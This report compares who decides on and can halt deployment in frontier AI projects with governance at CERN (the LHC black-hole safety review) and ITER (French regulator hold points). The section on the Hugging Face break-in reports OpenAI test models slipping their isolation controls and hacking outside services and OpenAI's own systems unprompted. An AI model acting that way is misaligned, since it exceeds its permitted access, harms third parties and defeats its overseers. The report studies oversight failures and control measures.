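# Who Decides Deployment in Frontier AI Projects Owned Jointly by States and Industry

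## The decisions to be made, and what ownership does and does not control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which cost very large sums to train. Private companies have built most of these models and largely decided what to do with them. Governments have mainly been customers and regulators, but they are starting to become part-owners. A European research lab with public and private partners launched on 2 December 2026, and officials in Washington have discussed taking shares in American AI companies.

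States, sometimes together with companies, have jointly owned large technical projects before, including the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion reactor ITER, the aircraft maker Airbus, the Galileo navigation satellites and the Intelsat communications satellites. In each, the partners had to settle who could take an expensive or dangerous step and who could stop it. For an AI project, the corresponding step is deployment, which means putting a model to use inside or outside the organisation that built it. A good deal of the risk arises before a public launch, although much of the public argument is about launches.

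### Six decisions, and which of them a developer can undo

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or "weights") that training adjusts until the model performs well. People make at least six decisions that carry risk between the start of training and the model's retirement.

| Decision | What follows from it | Can the developer undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start a training run | The project commits money and computing power, and a new model begins to act in test environments | Yes, by stopping, though the money is gone |
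| Continue after a warning | A model that has shown a danger sign becomes more capable | Yes, until something goes wrong |
| Deploy internally | The developer's own staff and systems begin to use the model | Mostly; the work it has already done remains |
| Release to the public | Outsiders use the model on the developer's computers | Partly; the developer can cut off access |
| Release the weights | Anyone can copy, alter and run the model | No |
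| Withdraw | Users lose a service they may depend on | Yes, if the developer still holds the only copies |

The sharpest distinction in the table is between a public release and an open-weight release. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the weights, so it can watch for misuse, ban accounts or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, because other people have copies on their own machines. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published procedure for dangerous capabilities, publishing the weights of an existing model can therefore trigger a new assessment, and testers should allow for attackers who retrain the model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that when nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only if somebody can prevent it in time.

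Internal deployment gets less attention than release, and probably deserves more. A developer's staff can use a model months before its release, or use one that is never released, and they may connect it to systems that no customer could reach. For models with strong hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users before external deployment, but before large-scale internal deployment it requires safeguards in case the model itself acts against its instructions.

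Each of the six decisions depends on many smaller ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions" and say that earlier ones, such as which tests to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor, can make it inevitable. A partner who joins the discussion at the release stage inherits all of these earlier decisions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

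No control over releases would have caught a harm that occurred in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI later explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

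The model involved was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI was not monitoring it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only during an audit in July, Rosenbacke and colleagues write.

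The choices that mattered were to run the tests with reduced safeguards, to leave monitoring off and to treat the May traffic as minor. None of these was a release, so a government with a veto over every OpenAI release could not have blocked them. Hugging Face, which bore much of the harm, had no say in any of them.

OpenAI's response also consisted of upstream decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it meant to deploy next. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards at a smaller scale. The post does not name the person or body that made either decision.

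The same post describes a new alarm system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Neither a council of member states nor a shareholders' meeting can convene that quickly, so the partners in a joint project would have to authorize staff in advance to pause, and could at most reserve for themselves the decision to resume. They would also have to fund the monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use as they run. Whoever controls the budget therefore has some control over safety, whatever the founding agreement provides.

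### Ways to hold power over a decision

A government that buys a tenth of a frontier AI company gains a tenth of any profits paid to shareholders, but perhaps no influence on any of the six decisions. Company law separates the claim on profits from control rights (the legal powers to decide what the company does), and a company's charter can distribute the two in different proportions. For example, some shares carry no vote, while others carry ten or more.

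Even a voting share gives less control than it seems to. Shareholders ordinarily elect directors, approve mergers and amend the charter, but they do not vote on training runs. The chief executive decides whether to release a model, so a shareholder who wants to stop a release must work through the directors who supervise the chief executive. A holder of ten per cent may be unable to sway even the directors. Voting power can also differ greatly from financial stake. OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the business but appoints and removes every director, as Stokel-Walker explained in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The investors who own the other 74% have no power to choose the board. At OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters after its stock market listing.

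A board seat provides more information than a small shareholding, because directors see papers that shareholders do not. But one director has only one vote, and a decision to release a model may never come before the board. In many legal systems, directors also owe their duty to the company, not to whoever nominated them. A minister may therefore not be able to rely on a nominee to vote as instructed, and a nominee who does so may be breaking the law.

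Partners who want a say in particular decisions usually write them into the founding agreement as reserved matters, which managers cannot settle without the consent of named owners or bodies. This gives partners a say only in the decisions listed. Lists written by finance lawyers tend to cover budgets, debts and the sale of the company, which include none of the six decisions. A golden share, often a single share of trivial value, gives its holder (usually a state) a veto over listed decisions. The British government has held one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce since it privatised the company in 1987.

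A veto can only block a step that somebody else proposes. It works for a release or the start of a training run, where nothing happens until someone acts, but it does little when the danger lies in continuing. If a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, the holder of a golden share has no proposal to refuse and needs a power to order withdrawal. The holder has the same problem with a training run that has produced a warning, unless the agreement requires fresh consent to continue. Anyone negotiating a state's rights in an AI project should probably ask for the power to order a halt or withdrawal as well as a veto, because a standard golden share provides only the veto.

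Parties with no ownership stake can also hold power over a company. A customer, funder or supplier of computing power can attach conditions by contract, and a public official with the power to object to the company's plans can in effect do the same. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who holds no shares in the company. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee, a body within the non-profit, explicit authority to require safety changes, up to halting a release that meets the company's own thresholds. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and often only after a breach.

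A public licence is a permission that the law requires before an activity may begin. Even the sole owner of a drug company cannot sell a medicine without the regulator's approval. In principle, the regulator's power does not depend on who owns the project, but a state that both owns part of a project and licenses it has a financial interest in its own licensing decision.

All these are legal powers, which can fail in practice. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was set to return and most of the directors responsible were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board can halt work for safety reasons. It does suggest that directors struggle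 to uphold a decision that employees and investors oppose. A state that supplies money or computing power might hold out better because it could withhold them, but a small shareholding on its own would add little.

### Five questions, and one company's answers

Because the same legal form can carry much power or almost none, a description of who owns a project settles little. Five questions get closer:

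1. Who proposes the step?
2. Who decides?
3. Who can block it? This means stop authority, the power to prevent or halt a step and not merely to advise against it.
4. What happens if the partners disagree?
5. Who answers afterwards, in the sense of having to explain the decision to someone who can impose a consequence?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 15 April 2025) gives a baseline from a private company. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these capabilities needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

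The procedure in OpenAI's framework begins with a planned deployment, but the framework does not specify who may propose one. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI intends to release, and agents meant only for internal use if they are a substantial advance. It has no approval step for starting an ordinary training run. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend different conditions.

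The group's role ends there, and the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The framework gives the group no ability to "filibuster", and the chief executive can decide without it. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the chief executive has the final say on those too, subject to the board. The state of the staff work behind these decisions is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

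The OpenAI Foundation's board holds the blocking power and may reverse a decision or impose a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and since 2025 has also had blocking power under the California memorandum. Independence is the weak point, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Outsiders can examine the company's work but have no comparable power. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including the evaluator METR, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

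The Critical threshold was first tested in practice in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The framework calls for halting further development of such a model "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused much of the work, but continued some training and testing that met stricter security requirements. It later confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

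*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, calls this exit condition "completely circular" because the company that must halt also writes the standard for resuming, and had not published it. The 2025 text supports this complaint, since it lists the security practices required for High models but has no such list for Critical ones. OpenAI expected at the time to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, the revision was still only planned. OpenAI did outline its new security measures that day, and it gave something up by delaying. But nobody outside the company could have told whether the condition for resuming had been met, and neither could an outside co-owner with no right to set or inspect the standard.

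The fourth question is easy to answer here because there are no partners. The chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can overrule the chief executive, provided it can enforce its decision. Two governments and a company with equal votes have no such chain of authority unless they create one.

OpenAI promises to account for major deployments by publishing its test results and reasoning, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Legal responsibility falls on companies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The chief executive is the individual with the clearest responsibility, and answers to a board that the Foundation appoints.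 If a state owned part of the company, the same government could both share in its profits and enforce the law against it.

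## CERN: a council of states and the safety of the Large Hadron Collider

At OpenAI, one person makes the final decision on a release unless the board steps in. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also has a chief executive, but that person answers to the owners, some twenty governments with equal votes. In 2008, CERN's managers switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around in which two beams of protons collide at almost the speed of light, although a few critics thought this could destroy the Earth.

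### One state, one vote

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN membership to states. Each sends up to two delegates to the Council, which sets policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget. Contributions follow national income, so a large economy pays many times what a small one does, but each state has one vote. The majority required depends on the decision. The figures in the last column are based on the twenty members CERN had in 2008.

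| Decision | Majority required | Votes needed in 2008 if all states voted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy | More than half of the states voting | 11 |
| Budget | Two-thirds of the states voting | 14 |
| New research programme, or a change to one | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
| Appointing or dismissing the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
| Admitting a new member | All members | 20 |
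| Amending the treaty | All members, in writing | 20 |

A quorum of the Council is eleven states, so six votes can decide an ordinary question when attendance is low. A state that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote, and one that does not take part in a programme usually has no vote on it. No single government can block an experiment that the others support.

The Director-General is CERN's chief executive and legal representative, attends Council meetings without a vote, and reports to the Council every year. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. A minister who opposes an experiment therefore has to win over other governments in the Council.

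Companies have no seat on the Council. They sell equipment and services to CERN under purchasing rules that the Council approves. The Director-General may accept gifts, but not on conditions that conflict with CERN's purposes. Neither a contract nor a donation gives a company control rights. CERN's purposes exclude work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or make them generally available.

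### Who cleared the collider to start

The worry about black holes came from mainstream physics. In 2001 the physicist Steven Giddings suggested that if space has extra dimensions, the collider might produce microscopic black holes, perhaps one every second. Critics feared that one might survive, lodge in the Earth and grow. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Johnson (2009), is the fullest account of what followed.

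CERN's management commissioned both safety reports. For the first, published in 2003, the Director-General chose a panel of six scientists, one of whom worked at CERN. They conceded that the collider might make black holes but argued that these would evaporate almost at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 and that nobody has observed. A year later two physicists, one of whom had helped establish Hawking's prediction, wrote that whether real black holes evaporate was still an open question. In 2007, with the collider nearly finished and the public asking questions, management set up a second group.

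The five members of this group published their findings in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four worked in CERN's theory division and the fifth at a Russian institute, though according to Johnson the first version gave the fifth a CERN affiliation too. They relied on a long technical paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five. Giddings and Mangano had sent it to the group before anyone else saw it.

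The review went beyond management. The President of the Council asked the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, for an independent opinion (CERN, *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, 2008, abstract). CERN (2008) announced on 20 June that five members had examined the papers and all twenty had then endorsed the result. The committee's members were external scientists, and one of the five had a Nobel Prize. But CERN released the papers only after the committee had approved them, so the reviewers had no public criticism to consider. When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published two objections in August and suggested raising the energy in small steps, Giddings and Mangano answered one objection within nineteen days but had not answered the other when Johnson wrote a year later.

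Johnson also shows that the conclusion became more certain as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". The safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee of "excluding any possibility" of danger. On 5 September, days before the first beam, the Director-General, Robert Aymar, said in a press release (CERN, 2008) that any suggestion of risk was "pure fiction". Nobody had produced new evidence between the first statement and the last. A Council member who read only the final version would not have known that the safety argument for neutral, stable black holes depended on observations of eight white dwarf stars.

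Nobody seems to have voted to start the collider. Aymar had told the Council in June 2007 that it would switch on the following May, according to CORDIS's *Large Hadron Collider ready by May 2008*. The record of the June 2008 meeting, the CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008), contains unanimous votes on the 2009 budget, the pension fund's investments and staff working hours. On the safety of the collider, the Council "took note" of the committee's conclusion. The decision to start seems to have rested with Aymar and other managers, who were carrying out a project that CERN had committed itself to in the 1990s. The Council could have intervened, but a delay would have needed a majority, so the start would have gone ahead if the states had split evenly. A permanent limit on the collider's energy might have counted as a change of programme and needed fourteen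 votes.

The first beam circulated on 10 September. Later that month a faulty electrical connection released a large amount of helium and tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. Repairs took more than a year. The first collisions came in late 2009, at reduced energy because of the accident, not because of Plaga's paper.

### Why no court ruled on the danger

Opponents sued in several places, but no court decided whether the collider was dangerous. A Swiss court dismissed a case because CERN has immunity there by treaty. On 29 August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to order a halt and giving no reasons. CERN has to offer private parties a way to settle disputes, such as arbitration, but it controls the form, and Johnson found nobody who had tried it.

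In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued under a U.S. law that requires an environmental study before major federal actions. The United States had helped pay for the collider but was only an observer at CERN, without a vote. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), decided sixteen days after the collider's first beam, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that this involvement was too slight for the law to apply. She also wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists".

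The appeal failed in August 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that the judges found that Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm" and that the American government did not control the collider. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) had made the second point in a brief for a group of physicists, arguing that the United States paid only 10% of the cost and that withdrawing this money would not stop the project. Johnson thinks an American court could have heard a case against CERN itself, because CERN relied on computing centres in Illinois, but no court has tested this.

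The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, came closest to addressing the substance of the safety question. A German woman living in Zurich wanted the German government to seek a CERN Council decision capping the collider's energy at a level that older machines had already reached. The court accepted that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that a scientific project's potential for "apocalyptic" harm must be practically excluded according to the state of science. It also accepted that if experts seriously discuss a possible catastrophe, or cannot entirely rule it out, a state taking part in the risky activity must refrain from it.

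The complaint still failed. The woman had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen, and the judges held that demanding that the government refute a warning was not enough. They also held that assessing disputed science is the executive's job, and that courts may review its assessment but not redo it. They therefore did not need to decide whether Germany must protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs. That is probably the most important question in the case for anyone planning a jointly owned AI laboratory.

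### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

With the courts out of the picture, everything depended on the safety reports. But a report can give only the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound, according to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Whoever decides whether to go ahead needs the overall chance, which includes the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

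P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if so, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report states.

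Lowering the report's probability estimate barely changes the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Using that figure in the formula instead of one in a billion still gives one in a million.

There is some basis for putting the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Physics may do better, but the American collider RHIC had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The corrected calculation still put the risk below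 one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but the experts had missed it.

"Probing the Improbable" counts the loss of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the chance of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case is only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. The paper finds no good basis for such confidence, though it stresses that its numbers are illustrative.

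The best reply is that the safety case does not depend on a single theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for 4.5 billion years. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² of them had at least the energy of an LHC collision, about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the collider's lifetime. The Earth has survived them, which is evidence that the collider is safe whether or not Hawking was right.

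The comparison with cosmic rays has a weak point, which they acknowledge. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. They reply that a black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun whatever its initial speed, and both still exist. A neutral one might escape them, but it would have stopped inside a much denser star, such as a white dwarf, and old white dwarfs still exist. Also, the effect that would neutralise a black hole relies on much the same physics as Hawking's evaporation, so a black hole that failed to evaporate would probably keep its charge.

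Ord and colleagues accept that layers like these make the case much stronger. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both fail only one time in a million. The chance of disaster if both fail could then be as high as 15% without breaching the limit of 1,000 expected deaths. So the dispute depends on whether the arguments are independent. The evaporation and white dwarf arguments rest on different evidence, which strongly supports their independence. But the same two people set out both in one paper, and a shared blind spot or a slip in the calculations could affect more than one layer. Ord and colleagues wanted other teams to repeat the work and a "red team" to attack it, which would have cost CERN very little.

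### What carries over to a laboratory with customers

The formula applies to any claim that a system is safe because tests found nothing. A developer's report that a model falls below a danger threshold is reliable only if the tests were sound. OpenAI's misjudgement before the Hugging Face break-in was an example of the "not A" case. The correction matters less when estimating the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because the stated odds are already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI as "very far from tiny". If a report already puts the risk at 10%, allowing for a flaw in the report hardly changes the estimate.

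A jointly owned AI project could also commission reviews as CERN did, but CERN's process had faults. The managers who wanted to start the collider chose the authors, and the owners' committee saw the reviews before the public did. An AI project could easily improve on this by having its council appoint the assessors and by publishing their report, with dangerous details removed, before the deployment decision.

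Frontier AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because nature provides no long record of such models operating safely. The safe use of older, weaker models is only limited evidence that a stronger one is safe. However, a person suing over AI might find it easier than the German complainant did to describe a believable route to harm, since developers publish lists of the dangerous abilities they test for.

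Deployment decisions would be different if the project sold its product. CERN had to approve one major start-up, of a single machine that its own staff could switch off. An AI company releases new models every few months to customers who come to rely on them, and each delay costs revenue. A council that meets a few times a year and takes note of reports would be reacting to releases that had already happened. Companies that invested billions would also want more than a supplier's contract, but a council with one vote per state would give them no vote.

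CERN's duty to publish is harmless and useful for physics results, but it would cause the most trouble in a "CERN for AI". A project that copied the clause word for word could come under pressure to release model weights openly, which cannot be undone.

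## ITER: seven partners and a national nuclear regulator

ITER, a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, has legal immunities as CERN does, but its founding agreement requires it to obey French safety law. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator used that law to refuse ITER permission to start assembling its reactor.

ITER is an experiment and will not generate electricity. Inside a doughnut-shaped steel vessel, magnets will hold a gas of heavy hydrogen at more than 100 million degrees Celsius, hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse and release energy. The aim is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for more than six minutes, ten times the heating power that goes in. One of the fuels, tritium, is radioactive, and the reactions release neutrons that gradually make the machine radioactive too.

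### Seven members who pay in parts

China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. The agreement's text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Each member sends up to four representatives to a Council, which normally meets twice a year. Unlike CERN's Council, ITER's has no rule giving each state one vote.

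| Decision | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Appointing or replacing the Director-General | All seven members |
| Total budget and cost shares | All seven members |
| Annual budget and programme | Consensus or, failing that, a weighted vote |
| Moving the manufacture of a part to another member | The same, plus the consent of the members concerned |
| Questions of safety, licensing and the environment | The same, plus Euratom's agreement |

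In a weighted vote, each member's vote reflects its contribution. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six pay 9.1% each, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), its annual safety report. But the most important decisions need unanimity, so a member paying 9.1% can block an increase in the total budget or keep a failing Director-General in office until the five-year term ends.

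The members contribute mostly manufactured parts, not money. Each has a Domestic Agency, a separate legal entity with its own staff and budget, which contracts with suppliers. The central ITER Organization specifies, receives and assembles the parts. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reports that Europe is making five of the vessel's nine sectors and South Korea four. For one of the modules built around these sectors, India made shielding, Russia supplied a port and Japan provided two magnet coils.

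This arrangement divides authority awkwardly. The Director-General must ensure the quality of every component, but the factory that makes it works for an agency set up by a member government. The Director-General can refuse a part that arrives late or does not fit, but the site then has to wait. The member that supplied the part also sits on the Council that supervises the Director-General.

Members in a dispute have few ways to force a result. The agreement provides for consultation, then mediation by the Council's chair, and then arbitration if both sides agree to it. No member could give notice to leave during the first ten years, Euratom can never leave, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia still had a role in ITER in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has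 cut ties with Russia* (2026).

The members are not liable for the ITER Organization's actions. If the organization causes damage, it must pay compensation under arrangements that the Council approves unanimously. If the compensation exceeds its annual budget and insurance, the members consult about raising the budget, which also requires unanimity. Full compensation after a serious accident could therefore depend on all seven members agreeing to pay.

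### Article 14 and the hold points

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the ITER Organization to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related subjects. Under a separate clause, its immunities do not reduce this duty. The Council cannot vote to suspend the duty, because that would take a treaty amendment ratified by all seven members. The agreement is less clear about enforcement. If the organisation defied the regulator, French courts might still need the Council to waive the organisation's immunity, though the question does not seem to have come up.

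Euratom represents France on the Council, so France has no vote of its own. France's power over ITER comes mainly from its nuclear regulator, ASN, which became ASNR after a merger in 2025. ASN rejected ITER's first licence application and asked for improvements. After a revised file, a public enquiry in 2011 and a review by independent experts, a decree of 9 November 2012 authorised the reactor. According to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion, no fusion device had gone through nuclear licensing before.

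In November 2013 ASN added detailed requirements, including "hold points", which are stages of construction that ITER may not begin until ASN has examined the evidence and given approval. In *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022), Gilles Perrier, ITER's head of safety and quality, explained that the licence approved a design, so at each hold point ITER has to show that what it has built matches the design and is safe.

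### The refusal of January 2022

The third hold point covers assembling the reactor in its pit. ITER regards the first weld between two vessel sectors as irreversible. ITER asked for approval in March 2020, but ASN found that the design was not advanced enough. It applied again on 1 February 2021, which gave ASN a year to decide. A week before the deadline, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, refused in a letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

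Many of the objections concerned radiation and weight. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the design limit allowed. Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive over time. More shielding might help, but it would add weight to the concrete slab under the reactor, and ITER had not finished designing it.

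ASN had allowed ITER to pour that part of the slab in 2014, on the understanding that ITER would later prove the slab could carry the load. Eight years later, ITER's model of the building still left out recent design changes, an extreme earthquake, and existing damage, such as the slab coming away from some of its earthquake bearings. The first two vessel sectors on site also had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that the planned welding method would work.

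ASN advised ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse. It also recommended a thorough design review, with outside experts, before ITER applied again. In an article published a month later, Perrier called hold points a customary part of regulation and described the errors in the sectors as "limited". ITER hoped to send its main answers by the middle of the year.

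ITER interpreted the hold point as a ban on welding, not on moving parts into the pit, although ASN's letter had said that assembly could not begin. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first module, weighing more than a thousand tonnes, into the pit. ASN mentioned this in its report on 2022 without calling it a breach, but criticised "a lack of safety culture" in ITER's handling of the misshapen sectors.

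Late in 2022 ITER announced another defect, cracks in the pipes that cool the thermal shields. These shields are silver-coated panels that keep heat away from the magnets. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the cracks to stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from manufacturing. ITER had planned to repair the misshapen sector in the pit, but it could not reach the pipes without taking the module apart. "We have no other solution but to remove it," said Pietro Barabaschi, the new Director-General, in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. ITER lifted the module out in 2023.

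ITER resumed installing modules in April 2025. That June it awarded the welding contract to the American company Westinghouse, although ITER still lacked permission to weld. It finished repairing the vessel's thermal shields only in July 2026, and by 26 November 2026 seven of the nine modules were in the pit. The last two should follow by spring or early summer 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), which gives no date for the welding.

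The hold point remained in force after the repairs to the first sectors. ASNR confirmed in its report on 2025 that assembly of the vessel could begin only with its approval, and that ITER planned to apply in 2026. A further decision in April 2026 required more information in the application. More than four years after the refusal, ITER still had no permission to make the first weld.

### What delayed the reactor

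ITER originally planned to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. In 2016 the Council moved the date to 2025, with fusion using tritium to follow in 2035. Under the plan announced in 2024, research starts in 2034 and full-scale operation in 2039. The start has slipped by sixteen years, but the latest change delays full operation by only about four. The new plan drops a brief early test and starts with a more complete machine.

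Costs have risen too, but the members pay their own suppliers, so any total depends on how someone values the parts. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors found that the estimate for Europe's contribution had grown by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). Voltgrid News quotes a trade publication's figure of €22 billion for the entire project, which is less than Europe's part alone, so the two figures cannot be on the same basis.

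The move from 2018 to 2025 came well before the 2022 refusal, and the best-documented cause is the way the partners ran the project. The agreement requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. In 2013 a team under William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control." Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reports that the team made eleven recommendations, including replacing the Director-General, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. The team also called for a realistic schedule and a nuclear safety culture. In 2014 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the American government could not set a reliable budget for its share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. Licensing may have added to the delay,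 since the decree came two years after construction began.

The Council met in special session in February 2014 and unanimously approved reforms to address every recommendation in the assessment. But it restricted the assessment to a small number of senior managers and Council members. Council chairman Bob Iotti feared that outsiders would interpret the assessment as a sign of major failure, according to The Dragon's Tales' *ITER Fusion Project Gets Slammed by Review* (2014), a blog copy of a *Science* news story. The public learned of the warning because somebody leaked the summary to the *New Yorker*.

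Manufacturing defects explain more of the later delay than the regulator's decisions do. In February 2022 ITER said that ASN's refusal had not affected its schedule, because the second module was still months from completion. The pandemic had already made the 2025 date doubtful. In its report on 2023, ASN attributed the halt in work on the reactor to the misshapen sectors and cracked pipes. ITER had to take the vessel apart, so it could not have welded it even with ASN's approval.

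The refusal may have saved time. If the regulator had given approval in January 2022, ITER could have welded two misshapen sectors together before anyone found the cracks, and would probably have had to undo the weld. But it might have found the cracks first, since the second module was not ready. The regulator could still cause a delay itself. If ITER applies at the end of 2026 and the review again takes a year, the decision will come several months after the last module is due in the pit.

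### How far the regulator's power reached

ITER's managers wanted to go ahead with assembly in 2022, and the Council had not stopped them. South Korea and Euratom, which supply the vessel sectors, both sit on the Council, so a vote to halt assembly would have drawn attention to their own suppliers' mistakes. ASN supplied no parts and did not need a majority to act. The case therefore supports the idea that an outside regulator that can withhold a licence can stop a step the owners would have allowed.

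ASN's power was limited. It could refuse on safety grounds, but not because the project was late or too expensive. It stopped the weld, but ITER still lowered the module. ITER later had to remove the module because of cracked pipes, which ASN's letter had not mentioned. ASN also learned of the errors in the sectors from ITER, which had measured them, so its oversight depended partly on ITER's candour.

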